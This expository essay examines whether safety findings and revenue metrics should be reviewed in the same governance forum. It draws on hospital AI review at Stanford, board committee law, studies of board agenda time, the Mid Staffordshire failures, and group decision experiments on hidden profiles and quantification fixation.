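# What Happens When Safety and Revenue Metrics Share One Review Forum

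## What a review forum is and how safety and revenue come to share one

A review forum is a recurring meeting where fixed members examine reports and then make or recommend decisions. Hospitals, banks, industrial companies and AI developers all run such meetings. The reports can contain safety findings, which are any evidence of possible harm, from a count of incidents to one expert's warning. They can also contain revenue metrics, which are figures for income, cost, usage, growth and return on investment. In a joint forum, the same people consider both. A separated forum covers only safety or risk, whoever its members are. The choice between a joint and a separated forum matters if it changes which risks people notice and act on. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning organisations to one arrangement or the other, so the evidence comes from interviews, records and comparisons between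 organisations that chose for themselves.

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, runs a joint forum called the Data Science Executive Committee, whose members lead the hospital and the medical school. Once a month the committee reads reports on proposed uses of AI. Hospital staff described how its data scientists prepare these reports in *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024). Every AI system proposed for deployment there needs a FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessment. For a first-stage report, the team defines the problem and works out who would act on the model's output. It runs a simulation to estimate how much good the model could do, given how many patients the staff can attend to. It projects the cost of building or buying the system, maintaining it and providing the care that follows from its output. It also interviews developers,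 clinicians and patient representatives about ethical concerns, such as whether anyone has tested the model for safety in a similar setting and whether a human can switch it off.

When Callahan and colleagues wrote their paper, the committee had reviewed six of these reports. Two projects went ahead: a screening model for peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) and a tool for improving documentation and coding. Three of the other four would need outside money, according to the financial projections, and Callahan and colleagues gave cost-related reasons for holding those three back. One was a model for spotting hospital-acquired sepsis. According to the ethics assessment, nobody had tested it in a clinical setting, and it was unclear what "safety testing" would mean for it. But the published reason for holding it back was that it would require external support,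 given the cost of the cases it missed relative to the benefit of those it caught. The coding tool advanced despite a concern that it could raise patients' own bills.

This is limited evidence, because there are only six cases, the team that runs the process wrote the account, and a printed reason rarely covers the whole discussion. A model for estimating calcium in the coronary arteries also had not advanced, although it looked financially sound. Callahan and colleagues also wrote that a project need not pay for itself, and that the committee favours projects whose ethical problems staff can monitor or fix by changing the workflow.

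Safety and money are still considered together after a launch. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, described ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. In the July 2025 pilot, 447 summaries averaged 2.49 claims each that the record did not support. The team presented the pilot's findings to executive leadership in August and received approval for a rollout that began on September 9. A later sample of 719 summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims. Shah and colleagues also reported a language model bill of about $1,500 a month and a possible saving of $2.2 million a year in clinicians' time, assuming each query saves ten minutes. They did not quantify the benefit to patients.

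Safety and revenue metrics can come to share a forum without anyone planning it. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single AI model into a workflow, so whoever approves a model is also approving spending. The data for both often come from the same records, such as a query log that shows the error rate and the running cost. Executives may also want the two reviewed together. Stanford's most senior managers "actually sit in those committees", the hospital's chief medical information officer said in a webinar covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Staff there vet a project's expected return as part of the FURM assessment.

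### Where the forums sit and what they can decide

The lowest level is the product launch review, where a team decides whether one system or new version is ready. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes such a review for a hospital AI agent. The team scores each candidate version against a full set of quality criteria before deployment, then collects clinicians' reports of failures and tracks technical performance and cost in the same cycle.

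An executive committee sits above that, comparing projects and allocating staff and budget. Stanford's monthly meeting belongs at this level, as does the management review in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The catalogue entry for the standard, *Information technology*, lists that review under performance evaluation, next to monitoring and internal audit.

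At the top is the board of directors with its committees, small groups of directors that each examine one subject and report back. Passing a finding up through these levels is called escalation. Board committees vary in how much they can do with a finding. In the English health service, they usually form an opinion on it. NHS Providers, the association of English hospital, mental health, community and ambulance trusts, advises in *Effective board committees* that a committee should judge whether plans are working, tell the board where confidence is low and recommend how to close the gap. The board then considers what to do. It is a warning sign, according to NHS Providers, when committee members behave as though they were in an operational decision-making forum.

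American company law allows much more. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs the many large companies incorporated in that state, a committee of even one director may exercise all the board's powers over the management of the business, to the extent that the board's resolution or the bylaws provide. The main exceptions are that a committee cannot change the bylaws, and cannot approve or recommend a matter that the law reserves for a stockholder vote, other than the election or removal of directors. Companies incorporated before July 1996 face a longer list of exceptions unless they opt out of it. A board could therefore give a safety committee the power to halt a product, but the section doesn't require it to. The section also protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's reports, which lowers the legal risk for other directors of leaving safety to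 the committee.

### Four things an organisation can separate

A company can have a separate safety committee and still review safety and revenue partly together. It can separate the agenda, the members, the criterion for deciding or the power to stop, and leave the rest joint.

Safety and revenue can have separate agendas but be reviewed by some of the same people. An English NHS trust's quality committee spends its meetings on quality of care, but its members include directors who also sit on the full board, which receives the financial reports. NHS Providers advises boards to compare what the quality and finance committees tell them. An agenda can also be split for a single project. When Stanford's data scientists assessed a plan to have GPT-4 draft replies to patients' messages, they skipped the financial projections and looked only at ethics.

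Separate members are common in hospital AI review, but they usually don't make the final decision. At Stanford, a university lab called HEAL-AI does the ethics part of the assessment. Its page *Our Process* describes interviews with eight to ten people for each tool, followed by checks from a panel of patients and a panel of AI ethics experts. The lab then writes its own report for the joint executive committee. HEAL-AI says the committee makes the decision, whereas Callahan and colleagues wrote that it recommends projects. In both accounts, the lab does not decide. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes a standing board of patients and community members at Mayo Clinic that hears about AI projects, raises concerns, and serves as an adviser to the institution's leaders.

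The criterion is the easiest of the four to overlook. UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, has a committee for AI that affects clinical care. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* excludes from the committee's remit any model with no clear link to care, such as one that predicts whether a bill will get paid. Money is still part of how the committee judges the models it does review, because its principles list cost-effectiveness alongside fairness and alarm rates. HEAL-AI, too, gives benefits "too modest to justify the investment" as one ground for helping the hospital say no. Conversely, a joint meeting could keep safety and revenue separate in its judgement by adopting a threshold rule, which forbids an action above a set level of risk whatever the gain, instead of a trade-off rule, which permits an action when its expected gain exceeds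 its expected harm.

Either kind of forum can have the power to stop a launch. A patient panel with its own members, agenda and criterion must still persuade others if it can only advise, while a committee full of revenue-minded executives can cancel a launch immediately.

### Why keep them together, and why not

People who favour one forum point out that refusing a product can also hurt people. If a hospital rejects a sepsis model, some patients may miss a diagnosis that the model would have prompted, and a body that hears only about the model's failures will not consider those patients. Supporters therefore argue that whoever weighs the harm of approving a product against the harm of refusing it needs the evidence on both.

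Another argument, which has some data behind it, concerns information. *Death by committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021) studied committees made up entirely of outside directors, meaning directors who are not company executives. These committees accounted for 25 percent of all director meetings in 1996 and 45 percent by 2010. The theory is that an executive who is a full member of a group has reason to tell it what he knows. If he attends only as a guest, he loses formal authority (the right to decide) but can still exercise real authority (effective control over what happens) by choosing what to disclose.

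The share prices fit that story. Adams and colleagues reported that when outsider-only committees held a larger share of meetings, the market reacted less favourably to outside directors buying their own company's shares, as if investors thought those directors less well informed, and the purchases performed worse afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in the committees' share of meetings went with a 0.72 percent weaker market reaction to the company's acquisitions. An increase as large as the one around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American governance reform of 2002, went with a fall of 2.49 percent in Tobin's q, a ratio of market value to the cost of assets. (With a different measure, based on the committees' stated responsibilities, the fall was only 0.45 percent.) These findings concern firm value, and Adams and colleagues wrote that regulators may be trading lower value for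 fewer corporate failures, a trade that someone worried about safety might gladly accept. But the mechanism carries over to safety committees, since one that excludes the people who run the product may hear less from them.

The case for two forums is that board time is scarce. According to *Board Overload* (2026), a typical board has ten members, meets eight times a year, and has to triage competing demands, often without clear guidance on how to rank them. In that triage, possible harms often lack the date and number attached to a quarterly result. People interviewed for *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*, a study of English hospitals, suggested that many boards discussed patient safety second or third, behind finances and central government targets. One said that boards "tend to defer to finance and activity", above all in a financial crisis. These are opinions rather than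 measurements of how boards spend their time, but a separate safety forum is meant to prevent the problem they describe. It keeps its time for safety even in a bad quarter, and members who haven't seen the sales figures can't dismiss a warning because sales are strong.

The second case is weaker if the separate forum cannot stop anything by itself. Its finding then goes up to a board that also reads the accounts, so safety and revenue still share a forum, and the finding may be only one paragraph in a committee chair's report. NHS Providers also raises the possibility that some boards form a committee because that is easier than confronting a difficult issue themselves.

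### Measuring attention

Both cases are claims about attention, which researchers have measured in several ways. The crudest is to check meeting agendas. *Is having quality as an item on the executive board agenda* covered 155 European hospitals and found that 54 percent had quality performance on the agenda at most board meetings. Agendas don't show how long boards discuss an item, so other studies measure time. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, found that most boards spent a quarter of their time or less on quality and safety.

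Even a careful rating scale can assume an answer to whether quality should have its own forum. *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, a study of 15 English organisations, rated boards on several dimensions. One line of the scale gave a high rating to boards that spent most of their meeting on quality improvement. Another gave a high rating to boards that left most of that work to a subcommittee and heard only the points that needed escalation. The second line rewards separation regardless of whether it makes patients safer.

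Minutes and transcripts get closer to what people said. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of nine companies controlled by the Israeli government. NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?* gives the sample as 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Boards saw a single option on 99 percent of the issues they discussed and disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3 percent. The disagreement rate measures decisions changed, but about three disagreements per hundred issues leave little data for comparing kinds of forum. The rate probably also undercounts influence, because a manager who expects a refusal may never bring the proposal. The remaining measure is the harm that followed, such as infections, accidents or losses. This is what people ultimately care about, but the worst harms are rare and can occur years after the meeting.

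Whichever measure researchers choose, they mostly end up with a correlation. Good management may lead a hospital both to discuss safety often and to have fewer infections. A company's record can also affect how much its board discusses safety. Tuggle, Sirmon and colleagues (2010), in *Commanding board of director attention*, analysed hundreds of board transcripts and found that directors' attention to monitoring shifted with company performance. If attention to safety shifts in the same way, a board whose company has just had an accident will show high attention alongside a terrible record. Oversight structures also change after scandals. American regulators first pressed for separate audit committees after the McKesson & Robbins fraud of 1938, and Sarbanes-Oxley came after Enron. Comparing companies that have a committee with companies that lack one may therefore partly compare those that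 have had a scandal with those that haven't.

A few studies get around this by using disturbances that the board did not choose. Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, used shocks to unrelated industries in which a company's directors held other board seats. The distracted directors attended significantly fewer meetings, management became less active and firm value fell. This is better evidence that attention has consequences than a correlation would be. But the shocks reduce attention to the whole company, including both safety and revenue, so the study doesn't show how directors would have divided their time between the two if they had attended.

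## How a shared agenda divides a board's time

A hospital's full board is a joint forum of ten to fifteen people. Its meetings end at a fixed time, so extra minutes spent on one item leave fewer for the others.

The organisational theorist William Ocasio explained why this matters in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). He defined attention broadly, as noticing an issue, making sense of it, and spending time and effort on it. Decision-makers act on the few issues they attend to, and those depend heavily on their situation, including the papers in front of them, the people around the table and recent events. An organisation creates these situations through what Ocasio called channels, which are regular meetings, reports and procedures, each with its own rules and members. On this view, a director who cares a great deal about patients can still spend a meeting on the overdraft.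 Changing the agenda should change what the same directors notice, but showing that patients then do better would require separate evidence.

### From the agenda to the minutes

Usually the chair settles the agenda with the chief executive, and a secretary collects papers from the managers who will present them. The people under review therefore supply much of what the board reads. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* summarises an American survey in which only 42 percent of hospitals reported that the board helped set the agenda for its discussion of quality. The chair then orders the items, allots time to each, and decides during the meeting which ones may run over.

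At each of these steps, an item with a deadline and an outside reader has an advantage. A budget shortfall comes with a deadline for giving a lender or regulator a plan, a figure that auditors will check, and a finance director whose job is to explain it. A ward that is short of nurses may have none of these until a patient gets hurt, so the chair can postpone discussing it until next month without any immediate penalty.

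English hospital board members have described outside demands on their attention. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* (Chambers, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey, run between December 2015 and May 2016, that drew 381 replies from board members at 139 of England's 154 hospital trusts. Respondents said they knew more about what mattered to regulators than about what mattered to patients or staff. They named financial pressure most often as a barrier to better board leadership. Some interviewees complained that proving compliance used up time they could have spent improving the service. Only 20 percent of those approached responded to the survey, so the busiest boards may be missing from it.

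*How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* reports a similar pattern from 60 hours of observed meetings. Organisations with weaker boards had long lists of priorities that came mostly from national demands, such as targets for waiting times and infection control. Infection control is a safety matter, so outside scrutiny doesn't always push safety down the agenda, but it favours the parts of safety that outside bodies measure.

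### A 180-minute meeting

Suppose a hospital board meets for 180 minutes and has promised to spend 25 percent of that time, or 45 minutes, on safety. Shortly before the meeting, the finance director learns that the hospital will miss its budget and that a lender wants a recovery plan by Friday. The finance item takes 75 minutes instead of 40.

| Item, in order | Planned minutes | Later items all cut by a third | Safety absorbs the overrun |
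|---|---|---|---|
| Opening business | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Chief executive's report | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Finance | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Waiting times | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Safety | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Strategy | 30 | 20 | 30 |

After finance, the chair has 70 minutes for three items that need 105. Cutting each by a third leaves safety with 30 minutes, or 17 percent of the meeting. But the waiting-time figures are due at the regulator, and the strategy item includes a contract that needs approval. If the chair gives both their full time, safety gets 10 minutes, less than 6 percent of the meeting.

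Shortening a safety item cuts discussion time disproportionately, because the presentation still takes as long. If the medical director needs 8 minutes to present the safety report, the planned 45-minute slot leaves 37 minutes for questions, while the shortened 10-minute slot leaves 2. In 2 minutes, directors can note that falls have doubled on one ward, but they can hardly find out why.

If finance runs over like this at three of eight meetings in a year, safety averages 32 minutes per meeting, or 18 percent of the time. The board could still truthfully say that safety was on every agenda, and a chair asked for safety's usual share might answer 25 percent. Taking safety before finance would protect its 45 minutes, although directors who already know about the shortfall may rush the discussion.

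### What the board at Stafford discussed

The Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, which ran Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands, neglected care for years while it concentrated on money and targets. A financial crisis at the end of 2006/07 left it looking for £10 million of cuts, according to Public Finance's *Trust board slammed for Stafford Hospital’s ‘shocking’ care failings*. It was also applying to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence from central government. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of care quality, found that finance, targets and foundation status dominated board meetings, according to the trade magazine HSJ. The board did not routinely discuss the quality of care, according to The Clinical Services Journal's *Financial priorities led to ‘appalling’ care*.

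The trust based its staff cuts on a budget fixed in advance rather than on how many nurses each ward needed. Public Finance, reporting on the first inquiry into the trust, wrote that departments had to find cuts to fit that budget and that staff had no part in the planning. To save money, the board also rearranged the wards in what the inquiry called an "essentially experimental and untested scheme". The World Socialist Web Site (2010), a partisan outlet relaying the Commission's figures, wrote that the trust cut 150 jobs and that its hospitals were about 120 nurses short. The board had said that most of the cuts fell on managerial and support services.

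The trust also did not look for signs that patients were suffering. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) found that the trust began to monitor clinical outcomes only in 2007, after Dr Foster, a health data company, reported that its death rate was high. Managers then put much of their effort into checking whether poor record-keeping explained the figure. For adults admitted as emergencies, the Commission calculated a standardised mortality ratio of between 127 and 145 over three years, where 100 means as many deaths as expected at similar trusts. Receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients on arrival. Doctors left seriously ill patients so that they could treat minor cases that were about to breach the national four-hour waiting target.

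Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired both inquiries into the trust, put most of the blame on the board. In *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry*, Francis (2013) wrote that the board had not listened enough to patients and staff and had tolerated poor standards. He attributed the failure partly to a focus on waiting targets, financial balance and foundation status at the expense of care. He also blamed the wider health service, where good news carried more weight than warnings and each agency assumed that another was dealing with the problem. The board had little outside pressure to reorder its agenda. HSJ noted that the Commission itself had rated the trust's services "fair" for 2006/07 and "good" for 2007/08, and that Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, approved the trust's application a month before the investigation officially began.

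The case fits the attention-based view closely, but inattention can't explain all of it. Francis (2010) wrote in the first inquiry's report, *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust*, that those in charge had known about many of the problems, and that many directors still thought they had done their best. Spending more of each meeting on safety might have produced more of the same insufficient action. The inquiries examined a single trust, chosen because its care had failed, so they can't show how many boards with similar agendas avoided disaster.

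### How much time boards give

*Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) reports a survey of board chairs at American nonprofit hospitals. The random sample of 1,000 hospitals, from a total of 3,410, included extra hospitals from the best and worst tenth on national quality scores, and 722 chairs replied. Financial performance was on the agenda of every board meeting at 93 percent of hospitals and quality at 63 percent, according to HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009). Only 42 percent of boards spent at least a fifth of their time on quality.

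A common guideline is for hospital boards to spend a quarter of their meeting time on quality and safety. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* summarises the main evidence for it, a 2006 survey of 413 American hospitals by Vaughn and colleagues. In that survey, 72 percent of boards spent a quarter of their time or less on quality, and about 5 percent spent more than half. Hospitals whose boards spent more than a quarter did better on an index of deaths, illness and complications. In a Canadian study, a third of boards met the guideline.

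Some boards spend nearly as much time on quality as on finance. In a 2010 survey of American health systems (groups of hospitals under one board), boards spent 23 percent of their time on quality, 25 percent on finance and 27 percent on strategic planning. But nearly all these figures are estimates. When another team asked 30 organisations how much of their board meetings went to quality, chief executives said 35 percent and chairs said 27 percent. An error of eight percentage points could easily put a board on the wrong side of the 25 percent line.

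The threshold is fairly arbitrary. Vaughn and colleagues compared boards above and below 25 percent, while Jha and Epstein used 20 percent. Neither comparison can show that care improves at a particular point or keeps improving as the share rises.

### Whether more time goes with better care

Jha and Epstein used national data, rather than board chairs' opinions, to score hospitals on 19 recommended practices for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals that scored well were more likely to have quality on every board agenda and to give it at least 20 percent of the board's time. Sixty percent of them considered quality when evaluating the chief executive, compared with 30 percent of low scorers. Jha and Epstein wrote that they "cannot affirm a causal link".

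In England, a board's engagement with quality was less clearly linked to its hospital's results. Jha and colleagues later surveyed 171 English hospital chairs, and the 132 who responded reported more expertise in quality than American chairs and more time spent on it. FierceHealthcare's *Study* reported that 98 percent of English hospitals had quality on every agenda, against 68 percent in America (the earlier account of the American survey gave 63). Patient safety or clinical effectiveness was the top priority for 72 percent of English chairs and 31 percent of American ones. One likely reason for the weaker link is that nearly all English hospitals had quality on every agenda, so that practice could do little to distinguish the better hospitals from the worse.

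Chairs in both countries tended to overrate their own hospital's quality, which may affect their boards' agendas as well as their survey answers. In *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list* (O'Reilly, 2009), James Reinertsen, a former hospital chief executive, said that boards tend to assume quality is already fine and turn to business issues. A board that assumes this will schedule less time for safety and have fewer chances to find out that it is wrong.

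Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, used surveys of nationally representative groups of American and English hospitals. They found that managers monitored clinical quality better where boards paid more attention to it, and that hospitals with better management gave better care. Putting quality on a board's agenda could plausibly improve care through better management, but the data can't show whether the board's attention came first. Daley Ullem, Gandhi and colleagues (2018), in *Research Summary*, a review for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, concluded that neither this study nor Jha and Epstein's had proved that board oversight causes better care.

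Botje, Klazinga and colleagues (2014), in *Is having quality as an item on the executive board agenda associated*, studied 155 hospitals in the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. Their executive boards run the hospital from day to day and meet about 36 times a year. The main outcome was a 0-to-27 index of how fully each hospital had set up systems for managing quality. Hospitals whose boards discussed quality at every meeting scored 2.53 points higher than those whose boards discussed it at few meetings or none (p = 0.03, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 3 times in 100 if there were no real link). But each hospital's own quality manager supplied the answers behind the index. One of the index's nine parts is also whether the board monitors quality, so some of the link is close to true by definition.

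Auditors visited and scored 63 of the hospitals, with less certain results. On compliance with quality procedures, scored from 0 to 16, the every-meeting boards were 1.23 points ahead, which could easily be chance (p = 0.355). On clinical measures such as preventing falls and infections, scored from 0 to 14, they were 1.85 points ahead, also not significant (p = 0.117). Boards that discussed quality at most meetings, a larger group, had a significant lead of 1.81 points on the clinical measures (p = 0.023). Botje and colleagues suggested that the audited sample was too small, which seems right for the clinical measures, since the two leads are nearly identical. None of the three outcomes is a count of patients who came to harm.

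The strongest contrary result comes from Ontario, where Hooper (2022), in *Measuring Board Impact on Hospital Finance and Quality*, used language-processing software to analyze the minutes of 36 hospitals rather than relying on anyone's memory of meetings. An earlier paper, *Measuring Boards Using Quantitative Tools from Natural Language Processing* (2020), had proposed such tools for measuring how much boards focus on finance, quality and compliance. The Ontario boards focused much more on finance than on quality or anything else. Boards that focused more on either finance or quality did not have significantly better results in that area.

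With only 36 hospitals, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so Hooper could have missed a modest benefit. Minutes are also an imperfect record of how long a board spends on each topic, because a secretary may write a page about a budget vote and one line about a long discussion of a patient's death.

In an October 2022 comment under the paper, Hooper suggested that directors' skills help explain why finance takes up so much of the record. Hooper reported that, among the 24 hospitals that published their directors' biographies, boards with more financial skills focused more on finance, and the mix of skills accounted for 48 percent of the variation in that focus. This fits Ocasio's argument that attention depends on who is present. The influence could also run the other way, because a hospital with money troubles has good reason to recruit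 accountants.

### Cause or symptom

Time on the agenda could improve care directly. Directors ask about infections, managers expect them to ask again next month, and monitoring improves, as in the pattern Tsai and colleagues found. But if good management produces both the agenda item and the good care, copying the agenda alone would achieve little. The weaker link in England fits this second explanation, since an agenda item that nearly every hospital has no longer indicates unusually good management. The link may also be weaker simply because there was little variation left to measure.

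Problems at an organisation can also lead its board to pay more attention to quality, as may have happened at one of the English organisations in *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* Its quality committee had lacked a quorum for three meetings, and the organisation was working through an improvement plan under special measures, the regulator's regime for failing trusts. All its discussion of quality took place at the full board, and the researchers gave it a low rating. Boards with high ratings often took their quality committee's report as read. Hooper's result therefore doesn't show that time spent on quality is useless. If failing boards spend more time on quality because they are failing, a comparison between hospitals could hide a real benefit from that time.

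More surveys of the same kind won't settle this. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* reviews 19 studies, none later than 2010. All but one collected data at a single point in time, and only five included objective measures of care. The reviewers counted six papers suggesting that managers' involvement helped and six suggesting that it had little effect, no effect or some harmful effect. Several papers were counted in both groups.

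Studying boards that had to change their agendas would be more useful. The Francis report of 2013 prompted such a change, and Chambers and colleagues found that boards had since moved quality up their agendas. But the report reached every English trust at once, so there was no unaffected group that could help separate its effects from those of the worsening finances, staff shortages and rising demand that followed. A better test would be to move safety to the top of the agenda at some boards a year earlier than at others, time the discussions, and track deaths and infections in both groups. For now, Stafford is a good reason to protect the time set aside for safety when the finance discussion overruns. The surveys give much less reason to expect that a board already spending 20 percent of its time on safety would see fewer deaths if it spent 25 percent.

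## How revenue figures and safety findings are weighed in one discussion

When a board reaches its safety item, someone has to mention the finding, and the others have to weigh it against everything else they know. Psychologists have tested both steps in experiments. Most of these randomly assigned people to conditions, so unlike the hospital surveys, they can show what caused a result. But the participants were mainly students and online volunteers making small decisions, and directors may behave differently.

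### Which facts people mention

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) showed that a group can have all the facts it needs and still choose badly. Suppose three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing, but no member knows all of them.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | What looks better |
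|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Member 2 | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Member 3 | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, since the best option stays hidden until the members pool what they know. Discussion ought to reveal it, because each member can tell the others two new things in A's favour and nobody has anything new to say for B.

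In one experiment, students at Miami University read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In 18 groups, every member read the complete profiles, and 83 percent of those groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Together, the members of each group had the complete profiles, yet only 18 percent of these groups chose A. The experimenters had told everyone that other members might have different information.

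Discussion tended to strengthen the mistaken preference. In one version, support for candidate B rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent after it. Afterward, members of these groups remembered more of B's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but showed no significant gain in remembering B's bad points, which they could have learned from each other.

Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why some facts come up in discussion more than others. People tend to raise facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact known to more people is more likely to be remembered and mentioned by at least one of them. Suppose five managers and a safety specialist meet, and each has a 30 percent chance of raising any particular fact they know. The chance that someone raises a revenue figure known to all six is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. For a safety finding that only the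 specialist knows, it is 30 percent. If there are four facts of each kind, an average of about 3.5 revenue figures and 1.2 safety findings will come up. The 30 percent is made up, and real speakers prompt each other, but the gap exists at any value between 0 and 100 percent.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all the facts, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Bigger groups typically talked longer and spent more of the discussion on facts everyone knew, without necessarily doing better. So adding managers to a meeting may not help the specialist.

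*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment designed to rule out the possibility that people fail at these tasks because they don't care about the answer or want different things. The researchers gave group members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, but the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Groups of AI agents are also prone to this problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) presents 65 hidden profile tasks for testing such groups, built after groups of language models consistently failed on an initial set. *Consilience* (2026) also describes groups of AI agents as reproducing many of the human failures.

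### One specialist among managers

A real review forum usually gives the safety specialist a written report and a place on the agenda, so the main findings have a much better than 30 percent chance of being discussed. There is good reason to give them that chance. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

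People may still choose badly after hearing every relevant fact. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates, then a record of a discussion in which every fact came out. The participants hardly ever found the best candidate. The record left nothing out and nobody rushed them into agreeing, so the problem must have been partly how they judged the new facts. A manager who already wants to launch a product may likewise hear the whole safety report and find reasons to discount it.

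The closest test to a boardroom comes from the Netherlands, where Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) put 141 paid board members of non-profit organisations in groups of three to choose a manager (*Quality of group decisions by board members*). The best of the three candidates had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each person's information sheet showed only three of the best candidate's strengths and all three weaknesses, against four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others. In a pre-test, eight board members who saw the complete profiles all picked the best candidate. Of the 42 groups that reached a unanimous decision, only eight (19 percent) picked that candidate. This is almost the same as the rate among the Miami students, so board experience doesn't seem to protect people from the problem.

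What people preferred before the discussion mostly settled the result. In 35 groups, at least two of the three members started with the same favourite, and 29 of those groups chose it. The results for the best candidate depended heavily on how many members supported that candidate at the start:

| Members who preferred the best candidate beforehand | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
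|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| One | 16 | 2 |
| Two | 7 | 5 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

A safety specialist who opposes a launch that everyone else favours is like the lone supporter, who won in two of 16 groups. Among Stasser and Titus's students, too, every group that found the best candidate despite the split information had at least two members who favoured that candidate from the start. This suggests that a second person with safety expertise could help more than a longer report from the first. However, the numbers are small and the supporters were not assigned at random. The lone supporters also had no special standing, whereas colleagues may defer to someone they know to be the expert.

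Directors can't easily tell when this has happened to them. On a seven-point scale, the Dutch groups averaged 5.0 for confidence that they had chosen the best candidate and 5.5 for satisfaction with the process. Neither rating was significantly related to whether they had chosen well. Half the groups used a procedure meant to improve the discussion, either assigning each member a candidate to represent or filling in a table of pros and cons. Three of these 21 groups found the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without a procedure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups with a procedure still felt they had weighed the pros and cons better.

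Appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option, may work better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the information weighs more heavily against the best option. A simpler idea, which Coffeng and colleagues didn't test, is to have directors read the safety report before the sales forecast, since their first preferences matter so much.

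Real boards could be better at pooling information than these groups were. The Dutch participants were grouped at random, took no notes and had to hand back their information sheets before the discussion, while directors meet repeatedly and have the papers in front of them. Familiarity seems to help. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that when members held different clues, groups containing people who knew each other were more likely to identify the suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues.

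According to *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, people may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe that a problem has a provably correct answer. This puts boards at a further disadvantage, because directors deciding on a launch rarely have such an answer. If most of the directors come from finance, as Hooper's comment on Ontario hospitals suggests is true of some boards, they will have even more revenue facts in common. But the Dutch groups still overlooked unshared facts, even though their instructor had told them that one candidate was objectively the best.

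### When only one side has numbers

Revenue usually reaches a meeting as a number, while a safety concern often arrives in words, and this difference alone can change a decision. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants in total. In nearly all of them, people chose between two options, each better on a different attribute. The researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which as words, symbols or a bar. People shifted towards the option that was better on the numbered attribute, a pattern the researchers called quantification fixation.

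One experiment compared the choices people make when two attributes appear in different formats with the choices they make when both have the same format. Two thousand people imagined promoting one of two software engineers. The first had a 95 percent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 percent chance of staying with the company. The second had an 80 percent chance of advancing and a 90 percent chance of staying. When an attribute appeared in words, participants could see the exact percentage the words stood for, such as 95 percent for "almost certain."

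| What appeared as a number | Share who promoted the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The first two rows don't differ significantly, so using numbers made little difference by itself. Support shifted when one attribute had a number and the other was described in words. Switching which attribute had the number changed support for the same engineer by more than 22 percentage points.

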